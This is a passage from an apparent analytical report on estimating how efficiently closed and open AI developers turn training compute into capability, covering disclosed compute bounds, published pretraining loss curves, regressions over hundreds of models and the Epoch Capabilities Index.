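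Anthropic's statement contradicted only Nesov's estimate of total compute. It gave no evidence about the number format, the model's size or the tokens per parameter, and Nesov used judgement to spread the correction over all three. Other combinations would also give a total below 10²⁶. Because Nesov revised the estimate to fit the disclosure, the new figure can't independently confirm what Anthropic said.

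It is also unclear whether the disclosure covers Opus 4.x. Nesov thinks it probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. Nesov also thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the disclosure.

### What the statement implies for closed residuals

Overstating a closed model's compute understates its multiplier by the same factor. If analysts have used figures that are too high for Claude, its true residuals are higher than they reported, and the correction can change a residual's sign. For example, an analyst who used Nesov's earlier figure for Opus 4.x and found a multiplier of 0.5 would conclude that Anthropic's recipe was half as efficient as the open one. With the revised figure, the multiplier would be about 2.1 (own calculation).

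The size of the correction is unclear, because "typically too high" gives no amount. The statement about 10²⁶ FLOP can't be used to correct any 2026 figures in the sample from Epoch AI's table, because none of the closed models released that year has a figure. Epoch AI's score-based estimates for older models such as Claude 3 Opus would be too high if McCandlish is right about Anthropic's efficiency. But overestimation is weak evidence for McCandlish's belief, because an outsider can also overestimate compute by guessing the wrong number format or too large a model.

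An upper bound on compute does give something, if it applies to a known model. Let C be the closed model's training compute and C* the compute at which the open recipe would reach the same score. The multiplier is M = C*/C, so if C is below 10²⁶,

M > C* / 10²⁶

If the open recipe would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the closed developer's multiplier M is above 3. If it would need only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, M is above 0.5, so the closed recipe could be better or worse than the open one (own calculation). M has no upper limit in either case, because Anthropic said only that many models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

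Because the bound covers only "most" models, an analyst who compares one Claude model with an open one doesn't know whether it applies to that Claude model. The most likely exceptions are the largest models, which people most want to compare. Even a Claude model within the bound could have used more compute than open models did, since 10²⁶ FLOP is 2.6 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and about 30 times that of DeepSeek-V3 (own calculation).

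### The loss curves

Pretraining loss comes closer to a direct measure of recipe knowledge because it excludes the effects of everything done after pretraining. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each position in a held-out text, the calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47% (own calculation).

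In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models and proposed that developers use the measure in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the numbers give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It then hardly changed for almost three years, apart from a dip with GPT-4.5. By November 2026 it had fallen to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

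Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The series covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. The researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

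The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart is time, so the bend alone can't separate better recipes from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on that axis, which is the version that a comparison at equal compute needs. The 2020 scaling law gives a sense of the amounts involved. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), the factor by which compute must grow to lower the loss from L₁ to L₂ is (L₁/L₂)²⁰. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra,

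(0.91 / 0.761)²⁰ ≈ 36

With an unchanged recipe, OpenAI would have needed about 36 times GPT-4's compute, or 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is right (own calculation). If OpenAI had used less, the difference would measure its progress in pretraining methods. However, the exponent comes from a different kind of text and a much older recipe, and raising the ratio to the 20th power magnifies any error.

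Nesov thinks recipes did improve. He infers from the loss curves that new pretraining methods became available in 2026 and had about the same effect as tripling the compute. He also suspects that both companies keep training existing base models. If so, several points on a curve may belong to one long run, and the compute for a later point would have to include the compute used before it.

The bend could also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI concedes its held-out set is small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the loss per token rises. A change in 2024 can't have caused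 a bend in 2026, but it could have hidden earlier progress, making the later fall look steeper by comparison.

Anthropic's series, measured on different text, is a partial check. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. It describes the curve as turning sharply down in 2026, but the average rate of decline less than doubled, from about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025 to about 0.031 a year between then and November 2026 (own calculation). The decline could have accelerated more sharply within these periods, but the figures offer little support for a sevenfold acceleration at Anthropic.

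### Models with the same loss and different scores

Kaplan presents these losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets one ability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty on the same scale. In the usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model's ability can therefore be estimated even if it hasn't been tested on every benchmark. Anthropic includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so outsiders can't fully reproduce its scores.

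| Model | Text used for loss | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's code | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI's code | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI's code | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's code | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 140.5 |

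GPT-4o and o1 predict OpenAI's code equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Their losses are probably equal because the two share a base model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives a best guess that OpenAI makes its reasoning models by training existing base models further, using reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can grade. If o1 started from GPT-4o's base model, the two entries of 0.904 describe the same network, and the whole difference in score arose afterwards. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) likewise attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

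GPT-4.5 had better pretraining but not that kind of reasoning training. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher on the index. Its loss is also clearly lower than o3's, but it scores 12 points lower. So for OpenAI in this period, reasoning training on an old base model raised the index score more than a much larger pretraining run did.

Epoch AI estimates that o1's extra training added at most 30% to its base model's compute, so a comparison at equal compute would place GPT-4o and o1 close together and count nearly all of the 15.5-point difference as residual. The same closed developer could look average or far ahead of an open one, depending on which of the two models an analyst chose. The multiplier also depends on a separate assumption, that the open developer could close such a gap by using more pretraining compute.

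The index scores call for some caution because the 15.5 points reflect both what o1 learned and the extra compute it uses while answering. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in the publicly available one. This favours Claude in comparisons between the companies but doesn't bias comparisons between OpenAI models.

Kaplan also chose the pairs to argue against OpenAI's proposal to base shared limits mainly on pretraining loss, and these are the models for which loss predicts capability worst. Over longer periods, capability scores do rise as loss falls. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 and the score rose from 140.5 to 179.4. Smaller reversals remain even among recent models. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8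 against 177.4).

### Measuring open models on the same text

Claude 1, a model from early 2023, has a loss of 0.313, while GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761. Each company measured loss on its own code and with its own tokenizer, so the lower figure does not show that Claude 1 is the better predictor. Some code is far more repetitive than other code and easier to predict.

An invented example shows how the tokenizer affects loss per token. Model A splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens, with an average loss of 0.80 per token. Model B splits the same file into 800 tokens, with an average loss of 0.95. Model A has the lower loss per token, but its losses over the whole file add up to 800 and model B's to 760, so model B predicted the file better. Dividing each total by the number of bytes gives a loss per byte of 0.20 for A and 0.19 for B. These figures are comparable because both models were tested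 on the same bytes.

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Even slopes need care, because the slope of loss per token also depends on the tokenizer and the text. Percentage changes remove the difference in units. Between March 2023 and November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 16%, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and that of Anthropic's fell by 24%, from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2 (own calculation). These figures do not show that Anthropic's pretraining improved faster, because some loss remains on any text however good the model is. If OpenAI's code contains more that no model could predict, the same progress produces a smaller percentage fall.

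OpenAI or Anthropic could get around this problem by downloading open-weight models, running them on the same private code and publishing the loss per byte, which would not reveal any of the text. Developers of open models often publish enough to calculate training compute, so the results would show how loss on that text falls with compute for open models, and a closed base model could be compared with that trend. If an open and a closed model used equal compute and the open model's loss were 5% higher, the scaling exponent used above implies that the open model would need about 2.7 times the compute to match the closed model's loss. An error of 1% in the ratio of the losses would change that multiplier by about 22% (own calculation).

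A shared measurement would also let researchers repeat the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 across companies. If a closed and an open model had the same loss per byte but different index scores, their base models would be about equally good at predicting that text, and the difference in scores would come mainly from post-training or from compute used while answering. If the closed model instead had a much lower loss at the same training compute, its developer would have an advantage in pretraining as well.

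The choice of text would still matter. A company's models may have been trained on code written in the same style or with the same internal tools, which would give them an advantage on its codebase that has little to do with general skill. More broadly, performance on one kind of text may not carry over to another, so Paloma (Magnusson et al., 2023) measures how well language models predict text from 546 domains of English and code. The release also included six baseline models of a billion parameters each, trained under controlled conditions so that researchers could compare pretraining datasets fairly. Later models may have been trained on the text in a public collection, a problem that private code avoids. The most convincing test would therefore use private text from several organisations and only base models, since post-training can worsen a model's prediction of ordinary text. The result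 would show how much compute an open developer needs to match a closed model's pretraining loss, but calculating a multiplier would still require the closed model's training compute.

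## Regressions across hundreds of models

Comparing one closed model with one open model relies on two training runs and usually on one uncertain compute estimate, whereas a regression uses many models. Mertens and colleagues fitted a regression to 809 models to find out whether developers differ in efficiency. They did not test closed models against open ones, but their coefficients include ones for OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which is enough to work out the comparison.

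### Where the method comes from

The approach goes back to Ruan and colleagues, who assumed that all language models draw on the same few underlying capabilities and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. A family is a set of models trained in the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. For a family f, the researchers fitted a line

P = w_f × log₁₀(C) + b_f

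where P is a capability score calculated from benchmark results. Solving for compute gives

log₁₀(C̄) = (P − b_f) / w_f

C̄ is the compute that family f would need to match a model with capability P. The formula requires only that model's benchmark results, so it works even for GPT-4. Turning C̄ into a multiplier still requires knowing how much compute that model actually used.

The lines fitted each family closely, but their slopes ranged from 0.13 for OPT, an older family from Meta, to 0.58 for Code Llama. With slopes this different, the multiplier depends on which recipe's compute is changed. At 10²³ FLOP, the fitted lines put Llama 2 at 0.12 and OPT at −0.15. OPT would need about 120 times more compute to reach Llama 2's level, while Llama 2 could match OPT with 3.3 times less (own calculation). For closed and open models, the question is how much more compute the weaker recipe would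 need, as in the OPT figure, and a shallow slope makes that number very large.

### One slope for all developers

Mertens and colleagues simplified the method by giving every developer the same slope:

log-odds = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here δ is the effect of the release period, ν is the developer effect, and ε is the model effect, which is the residual. The three release periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. Ten major developers each have their own effect. The others fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the lowest-compute group is the baseline.

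Assuming a common slope keeps the number of coefficients manageable, but it is a strong assumption. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that ignoring systematic differences between families can make predictions less accurate.

Most of the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face tested open-weight models until March 2025. Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from TIGER Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro. The models' developers reported some of those scores themselves. The leaderboard did not list training tokens, so the researchers collected them by hand from papers and model pages. If a fine-tuned model had no token count of its own, they used its base model's. They found counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 leaderboard entries, so the sample contains far fewer pretraining runs than models.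 They left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering.

The estimated slope is 0.789, with a standard error of 0.192. Shared progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. The regression shows no shared improvement between the middle and last periods, whose period effects are 0.702 and 0.692.

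The developer effects, converted with M = 10^(ν/β), look like this:

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Multiplier over small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| Qwen | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
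| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

Mertens and colleagues give the multipliers for Microsoft and DeepSeek and the maximum of 61; the others are this report's calculations from their coefficients. The top three developers all publish weights, so the ranking does not divide neatly into closed and open. A high rank also does not necessarily mean better frontier methods. Microsoft trained its small Phi models on synthetic data, and Nvidia's models include Minitron, which it made by shrinking a larger model.

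Models from the same developer also differ a great deal. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. At the estimated slope, this equals 1.27 in log-odds, about the difference between scores of 50% and 78% (own calculation). Anyone who compares one model from each of two developers could easily mistake a good or bad training run for a difference between companies.

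### What the 80–90% refers to

The study's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short public summary, features it prominently. The figure is not a comparison of closed and open models, so it does not show that recipe knowledge explains little of the difference between them.

Across the whole sample, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explained 14%, and 47% was left over as model effects. Mertens and colleagues calculated these shares with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the groups of variables to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each group improves the fit.

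The frontier figure comes from a different calculation. For a single top model, the researchers added up the fitted terms and took compute's share of the total. This share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The result depends on the compute level chosen as the starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. Starting at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny training run, reproduces both published shares. The study's figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, is 9.6 powers of ten higher, which contributes 7.6 in log-odds. Shared progress adds 0.7 and OpenAI's developer effect 0.8, while GPT-4.5's own model effect subtracts 0.5. The total is 8.6, of which 7.6 is 88%. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP would reduce the share to 73%. Apart from the study's published figures, these calculations are this report's own.

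The 88% is therefore compute's share of the gap between GPT-4.5 and a very small model. Compute would explain none of the gap between GPT-4.5 and an open model trained with the same compute, however large its share of the first gap.

The change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 is easier to interpret. GPT-4.5's score is 2.5 higher in log-odds, and the extra compute predicts an increase of 2.9. Shared progress and the change of developer add 1.0, and the change in model effects subtracts 1.3. About 0.5 of that reduction arises because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models. The rest arises because Llama 2 70B did unusually well for its compute among Meta's models (own calculation). If Epoch AI's lower estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is right, the contribution of compute falls to about 2.1, which is still most of the change (own calculation at the same slope).

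### OpenAI and Anthropic against open developers

To compare two developers, take the difference between their effects and divide it by the slope. For OpenAI and DeepSeek in the full sample,

M = 10^((0.805 − 0.282) / 0.789) ≈ 4.6

At equal compute and in the same period, DeepSeek would have needed about 4.6 times the compute to match OpenAI's average score. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on the 122 models from major developers, and then separately on the 61 of those with above-median compute. The same formula gives the following multipliers (own calculation):

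| Comparison | All 809 models | Major developers | Major developers, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over DeepSeek | 4.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| OpenAI over Meta | 2.2 | 1.8 | 31 |
| OpenAI over Qwen | 1.5 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Anthropic over DeepSeek | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic over Meta | 1.8 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Anthropic over Qwen | 1.2 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Slope used | 0.789 | 0.885 | 0.467 |

Google is left out because it makes both closed Gemini models and open Gemma models but has only one coefficient. Of the 18 multipliers, 16 favour the closed developer, but these 16 are not independent, because the same models appear in all three samples and every figure for OpenAI and Anthropic uses the same few compute estimates. The advantage over Meta could be a factor of two or a factor of 31.

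Much of the swing comes from the slope. Let g be the difference between two models' scores in log-odds and R the ratio of the closed model's compute to the open model's. Substituting the residual into the formula for the multiplier gives

log₁₀(M) = g / b − log₁₀(R)

A flatter slope b increases the first term and does not change the second. Suppose a closed model used ten times an open model's compute and scored 1.0 higher in log-odds. With those scores and compute fixed, the multiplier is 1.9 at a slope of 0.789 and 14 at a slope of 0.467 (own calculation). The extra compute accounts for most of the lead at the steeper slope but less than half at the flatter one, where each unit of the remainder would also take more compute to make up.

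Restricting the sample to large models changes the estimated leads as well as the slope. OpenAI's lead over Meta grew from 0.270 to 0.698 in log-odds. At the original slope, this would have raised the multiplier from 2.2 to 7.7, and the flatter slope raised it further to 31. OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 0.523 to 0.292, which nearly cancelled the effect of the flatter slope (own calculation). The similarity between the DeepSeek multipliers, 4.6 in the full sample and 4.2 for large models, is therefore partly a coincidence and weaker confirmation than it appears.

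Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to about 0.80 in the last, but the differences were well within the margin of error. The slope varied more with model size. It was 1.096 for the smaller half of major developers' models and 0.467 for the larger half, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors if the two samples are independent (own calculation). Returns to compute may diminish at the top of MMLU-Pro, but random errors in the compute data would also flatten the slope, as would overestimates for the largest models.

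The Nvidia result in the large-model sample is also odd. Nvidia has no coefficient there and is presumably the baseline, and every other developer's effect is more than 2 higher in log-odds. Taken literally, this would make Meta about 22,000 times as efficient as Nvidia among large models, although Nvidia is 13 times as efficient as Meta in the full sample (own calculation). One unusual Nvidia model could produce this result. It does not directly affect the gap between OpenAI and Meta, but some of these effects rest on very little data.

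### How uncertain OpenAI's effect is

The regression estimate is too imprecise to show whether OpenAI is more efficient than a typical small developer. OpenAI's effect is 0.805, with a standard error of 0.692. At the full-sample slope, one standard error corresponds to a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. OpenAI's multiplier over small developers is 10, so one standard error in each direction gives a range from 1.4 to 79. A conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 550 (own calculation, holding the slope fixed).

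Most of this uncertainty probably comes from the slope. Mertens and colleagues clustered their standard errors by developer, and giving each developer its own effect forces that developer's residuals to average zero. The scatter among OpenAI's models therefore adds almost nothing to OpenAI's standard error, which mainly reflects uncertainty about the shared coefficients, multiplied by how far OpenAI's compute lies from the baseline group's. OpenAI's standard error of 0.692 is 3.6 times the slope's 0.192, about what we would expect if its models used some 4,000 times as much compute as small developers' models (own calculation). This would also explain why Microsoft and Nvidia, whose models are mostly small, have such narrow margins of error.

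The comparison with Meta is less uncertain than the comparison with small developers, because an error in the slope would move OpenAI's and Meta's effects in the same direction. The paper does not publish the covariances needed to calculate the margin of error properly. If the slope were the only source of error, the standard error of OpenAI's lead over Meta would be about 0.41, equivalent to a factor of 3.3, and the multiplier of 2.2 would have a one-standard-error range of 0.7 to 7.4 (own calculation). None of these ranges includes errors in the compute figures.

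### Removing the most doubtful compute figures

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose sizes and token counts came from LifeArchitect.ai, which left 793 models. The slope is still about 0.8 (own calculation from the contributions they report). This is unsurprising, since open models make up nearly all of the sample with or without those 16.

The rerun supports the claim that scores rise with compute. It is much less useful for comparing closed and open developers, because it drops much of the evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic, and the best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, is open. It can't support OpenAI's 4.6-fold advantage.

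Even the rerun's result about the frontier is doubtful, because the researchers overestimated DeepSeek-V3's training compute. They give it as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a count of all the model's parameters. The correct count uses only active parameters and gives 10^24.5 FLOP. With that figure, compute grew about fourfold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, not about 80-fold as in the study.

The correction reverses the result. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B in log-odds, and the study attributes 1.5 of that to scale. With the correct compute, scale contributes about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the difference, and better methods account for the rest (own calculation at the same slope). The study's table for the rerun also contains an arithmetic error. It gives the total change as 2.5, but the four components add up to 1.2.

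The same error makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. Because DeepSeek-V3's compute is overstated 18-fold, its multiplier is 18 times too low. The correction to DeepSeek's developer effect is probably smaller, since that effect averages over several models. If the full factor of 18 did apply, OpenAI's advantage of 4.2 among large models would become 0.23, making DeepSeek the more efficient of the two (own calculation). If GPT-4.5's compute is also overstated, correcting it would raise OpenAI's estimated efficiency. With errors this large on both sides, it is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepSeek was more efficient.

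### When the best recipes get the most compute

A regression can also give wrong estimates when the data are perfect. Developers test recipes in small runs and use the ones that work in their largest runs. Large models then have better recipes as well as more compute, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the effect of the recipe.

Let b be the true slope, and suppose that recipe quality rises by s in log-odds with each tenfold increase in compute. A regression without a measure of recipe quality will estimate a slope of b + s. If a closed model has R times the compute of an open one, the measured residual is too small by s × log₁₀(R), which reduces the multiplier. The analyst then divides that residual by a slope that is too steep, which reduces the multiplier further.

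For example, let b be 0.6 and s be 0.2, and suppose the closed model has ten times the compute and a true residual of 0.5. Its score is 1.1 higher in log-odds. The regression attributes 0.8 of this to compute and leaves a residual of 0.3, which gives a multiplier of 2.4. The true multiplier is 10^(0.5/0.6), or 6.8 (own calculation).

Developer effects solve part of the problem. If OpenAI always has better recipes and uses more compute, its effect absorbs the difference in quality, and the slope comes from comparing OpenAI's models with one another. But developer effects don't account for choices within a company. If a developer tests five recipes and scales up the best one, the estimated slope is still too steep. The same happens if its methods improve as its models grow, since the period effects remove only the improvement that all developers share. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that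 a fixed developer effect can't capture innovations that change over time, which end up in the model effects.

The developer effects also give less protection than one would expect from the equation. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten developers that have their own effects. The other 687 fall into three broad groups, so a skilled developer with a large budget can still steepen the slope within each group.

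The bias could also run the other way. A company with plenty of chips and a mediocre recipe may use more compute to get close to the frontier. If enough companies do this, the estimated slope will be too flat and the closed multiplier too high. It isn't clear from the data which tendency is stronger. Slopes within a model family largely avoid the problem because the recipe stays the same while the size changes. This is a good reason to prefer Ruan and colleagues' lines where a developer has released enough sizes. For closed developers, outsiders rarely have several models with the same recipe and known compute.

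### What fills the residual when recipes are visible

A developer effect measures an advantage without identifying its source. For open models, researchers can look at how each model was designed and trained. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) catalogued 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, recording details of their architecture and the mix of web pages, code, books and other text in their training data. They then trained one set of predictors using only parameters and training tokens, and another that also used the additional features.

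The additional recipe features reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by about 3% on the mathematics test MathQA and 28% on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. On MMLU with five worked examples, the average error fell from 3.97 to 3.54 percentage points. Recipe features matter, but most of the error that remained after accounting for size and tokens persisted even when the researchers added every feature they could document.

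The mix of training data mattered more than most architectural choices. Models trained on more than about 20–25% code did better on programming but worse on several tests of ordinary language, and Liu and colleagues put the best compromise at 15–25%. They checked this by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures. The results mostly matched the predictions, although the models were small and were trained on only 10 billion tokens. Common architectural options, such as different ways of encoding word order, made modest differences after a correction for bias from noisy results.

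Many developers had not published their data mix, so the researchers estimated it by having each model generate text from an empty prompt and classifying the output. For models with documented data, the estimated share of web text correlated at 0.92 with the true share. Outsiders can do this with a downloaded base model, but a closed developer usually offers only a post-trained version, whose output is weaker evidence of its pretraining data.

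The evidence is observational, and developers are less likely to release models that turn out badly. The sample also excludes mixture-of-experts and post-trained models, which leaves out two likely sources of an advantage for current closed developers. Still, the evidence favors better data over other explanations of the residual. A company with better data could be well above the regression line without any unusual architecture.

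### Mathematics and reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, with 785 models. Compute again accounted for most of the top models' performance, 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. Developers' methods mattered somewhat more than on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress amounted to a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of model effects was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

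The replication is a poor guide to closed models. Their scores came mostly from Epoch AI, which gave models no worked examples in the prompt, while Hugging Face gave four. Any effect of this difference on scores would be included in the estimated effects of the closed developers.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, extended the evidence on open models to March 2026. They combined about 5,000 existing results with more than 2,000 new ones, including results for newer families such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They estimated the score that only 2% of models at a given compute exceed, rather than the average score. They fitted this boundary to one period and checked how well it held in the next.

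On MMLU-Pro, the boundary hardly moved between mid-2024 and early 2025. This agrees with Mertens and colleagues, who found nearly equal period effects for their last two periods, and suggests that the best open recipes were not gaining much on this test at fixed compute. On MATH Level 5, the boundary kept rising. Zhang and colleagues found that closed frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose clearly with compute, while their scores on two mathematics tests showed no such pattern. When the slope of score against compute is close to zero, dividing by it gives an enormous or meaningless multiplier.

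Their compute figure covers only the pretraining of the base model, so any gain from reinforcement learning appears as a higher score at the same compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the size of such gains by fitting scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then calculating how much compute would have been needed to match o1. Matching o1 on GPQA Diamond would have taken about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was a gain equivalent to about ten times the compute, within a range of 1 to 100 times. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of the gain came from training and half from thinking for longer before answering.

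A factor of ten is larger than OpenAI's estimated advantage over DeepSeek or, in the full sample, over Meta. If a regression mixed reasoning and ordinary models, the developers that adopted reasoning first would seem to have better recipes for all their models. When Mertens and colleagues put their ten reasoning models back in, the overall decomposition stayed the same, but progress at the frontier depended less on scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that two separate trends fitted its capability data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. A regression would need at least a separate line for reasoning models, and preferably data on the compute they use per answer.

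Estimates of progress that include post-training are also much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and found that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The 7.5-fold shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' regression equals about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods (own calculation). The lower figure is an average across the field, while the higher one follows the most efficient models. Mertens and colleagues' data show a similar contrast. The least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. At such rates, a few months' difference in release date can have as large an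 effect as the closed developers' estimated advantage, and periods of nine months or a year are too long to remove that effect.

Updating the comparison to current closed models is harder still because the compute data are missing. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) omits o1 and many other top models for this reason.

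## Matched pairs of models on a common capability scale

Most models in those regressions are small, and each regression used a single benchmark. An analyst can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare two frontier models more broadly. Epoch AI's table lists training compute next to the score for some models, so the analyst can calculate residuals pair by pair.

### How the scale works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used the S-shaped curve described earlier, with a separate slope for each benchmark:

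expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In log-odds the curve becomes a straight line, α(θ − d), so the earlier formula for the multiplier still works if ECI points replace log-odds. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until they reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. Two models with no test in common can be compared because other models took tests that overlap with both.

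The fit uses only benchmark results. If it also used training compute or release dates, the index would already contain some of the relationship that a comparison at equal compute is meant to measure.

A lead in percentage points means little by itself because benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of the same difficulty. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

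Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary units so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits its statistical model with new data. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from April 2025, had 135.5 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and has 139.7 in the 2026 table. At the conversion rate derived below, that revision alone would change a multiplier by a factor of almost three (own calculation).

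### From scores to sixfold a year

Ho and colleagues used the scale to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They described each model by

θ = k × ln(C) + q

where C is training compute, k is the return to compute and q is the quality of the recipe.

They estimated k within families of models that share a recipe, which largely avoids mistaking better methods for the effect of compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. The researchers then subtracted k × ln(C) from the capability of each frontier model to find its q, leaving out models trained on a stronger model's outputs. Among the rest, q rose by 0.297 a year. Holding capability fixed, the compute required falls each year by a factor of

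e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The Llama 2 slope gives a factor of 4 a year, and the flatter Llama 3.1 slope gives 20. The confidence intervals for the three families together run from 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of within families, gives 2.7. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other estimates, all around three- or fourfold a year.

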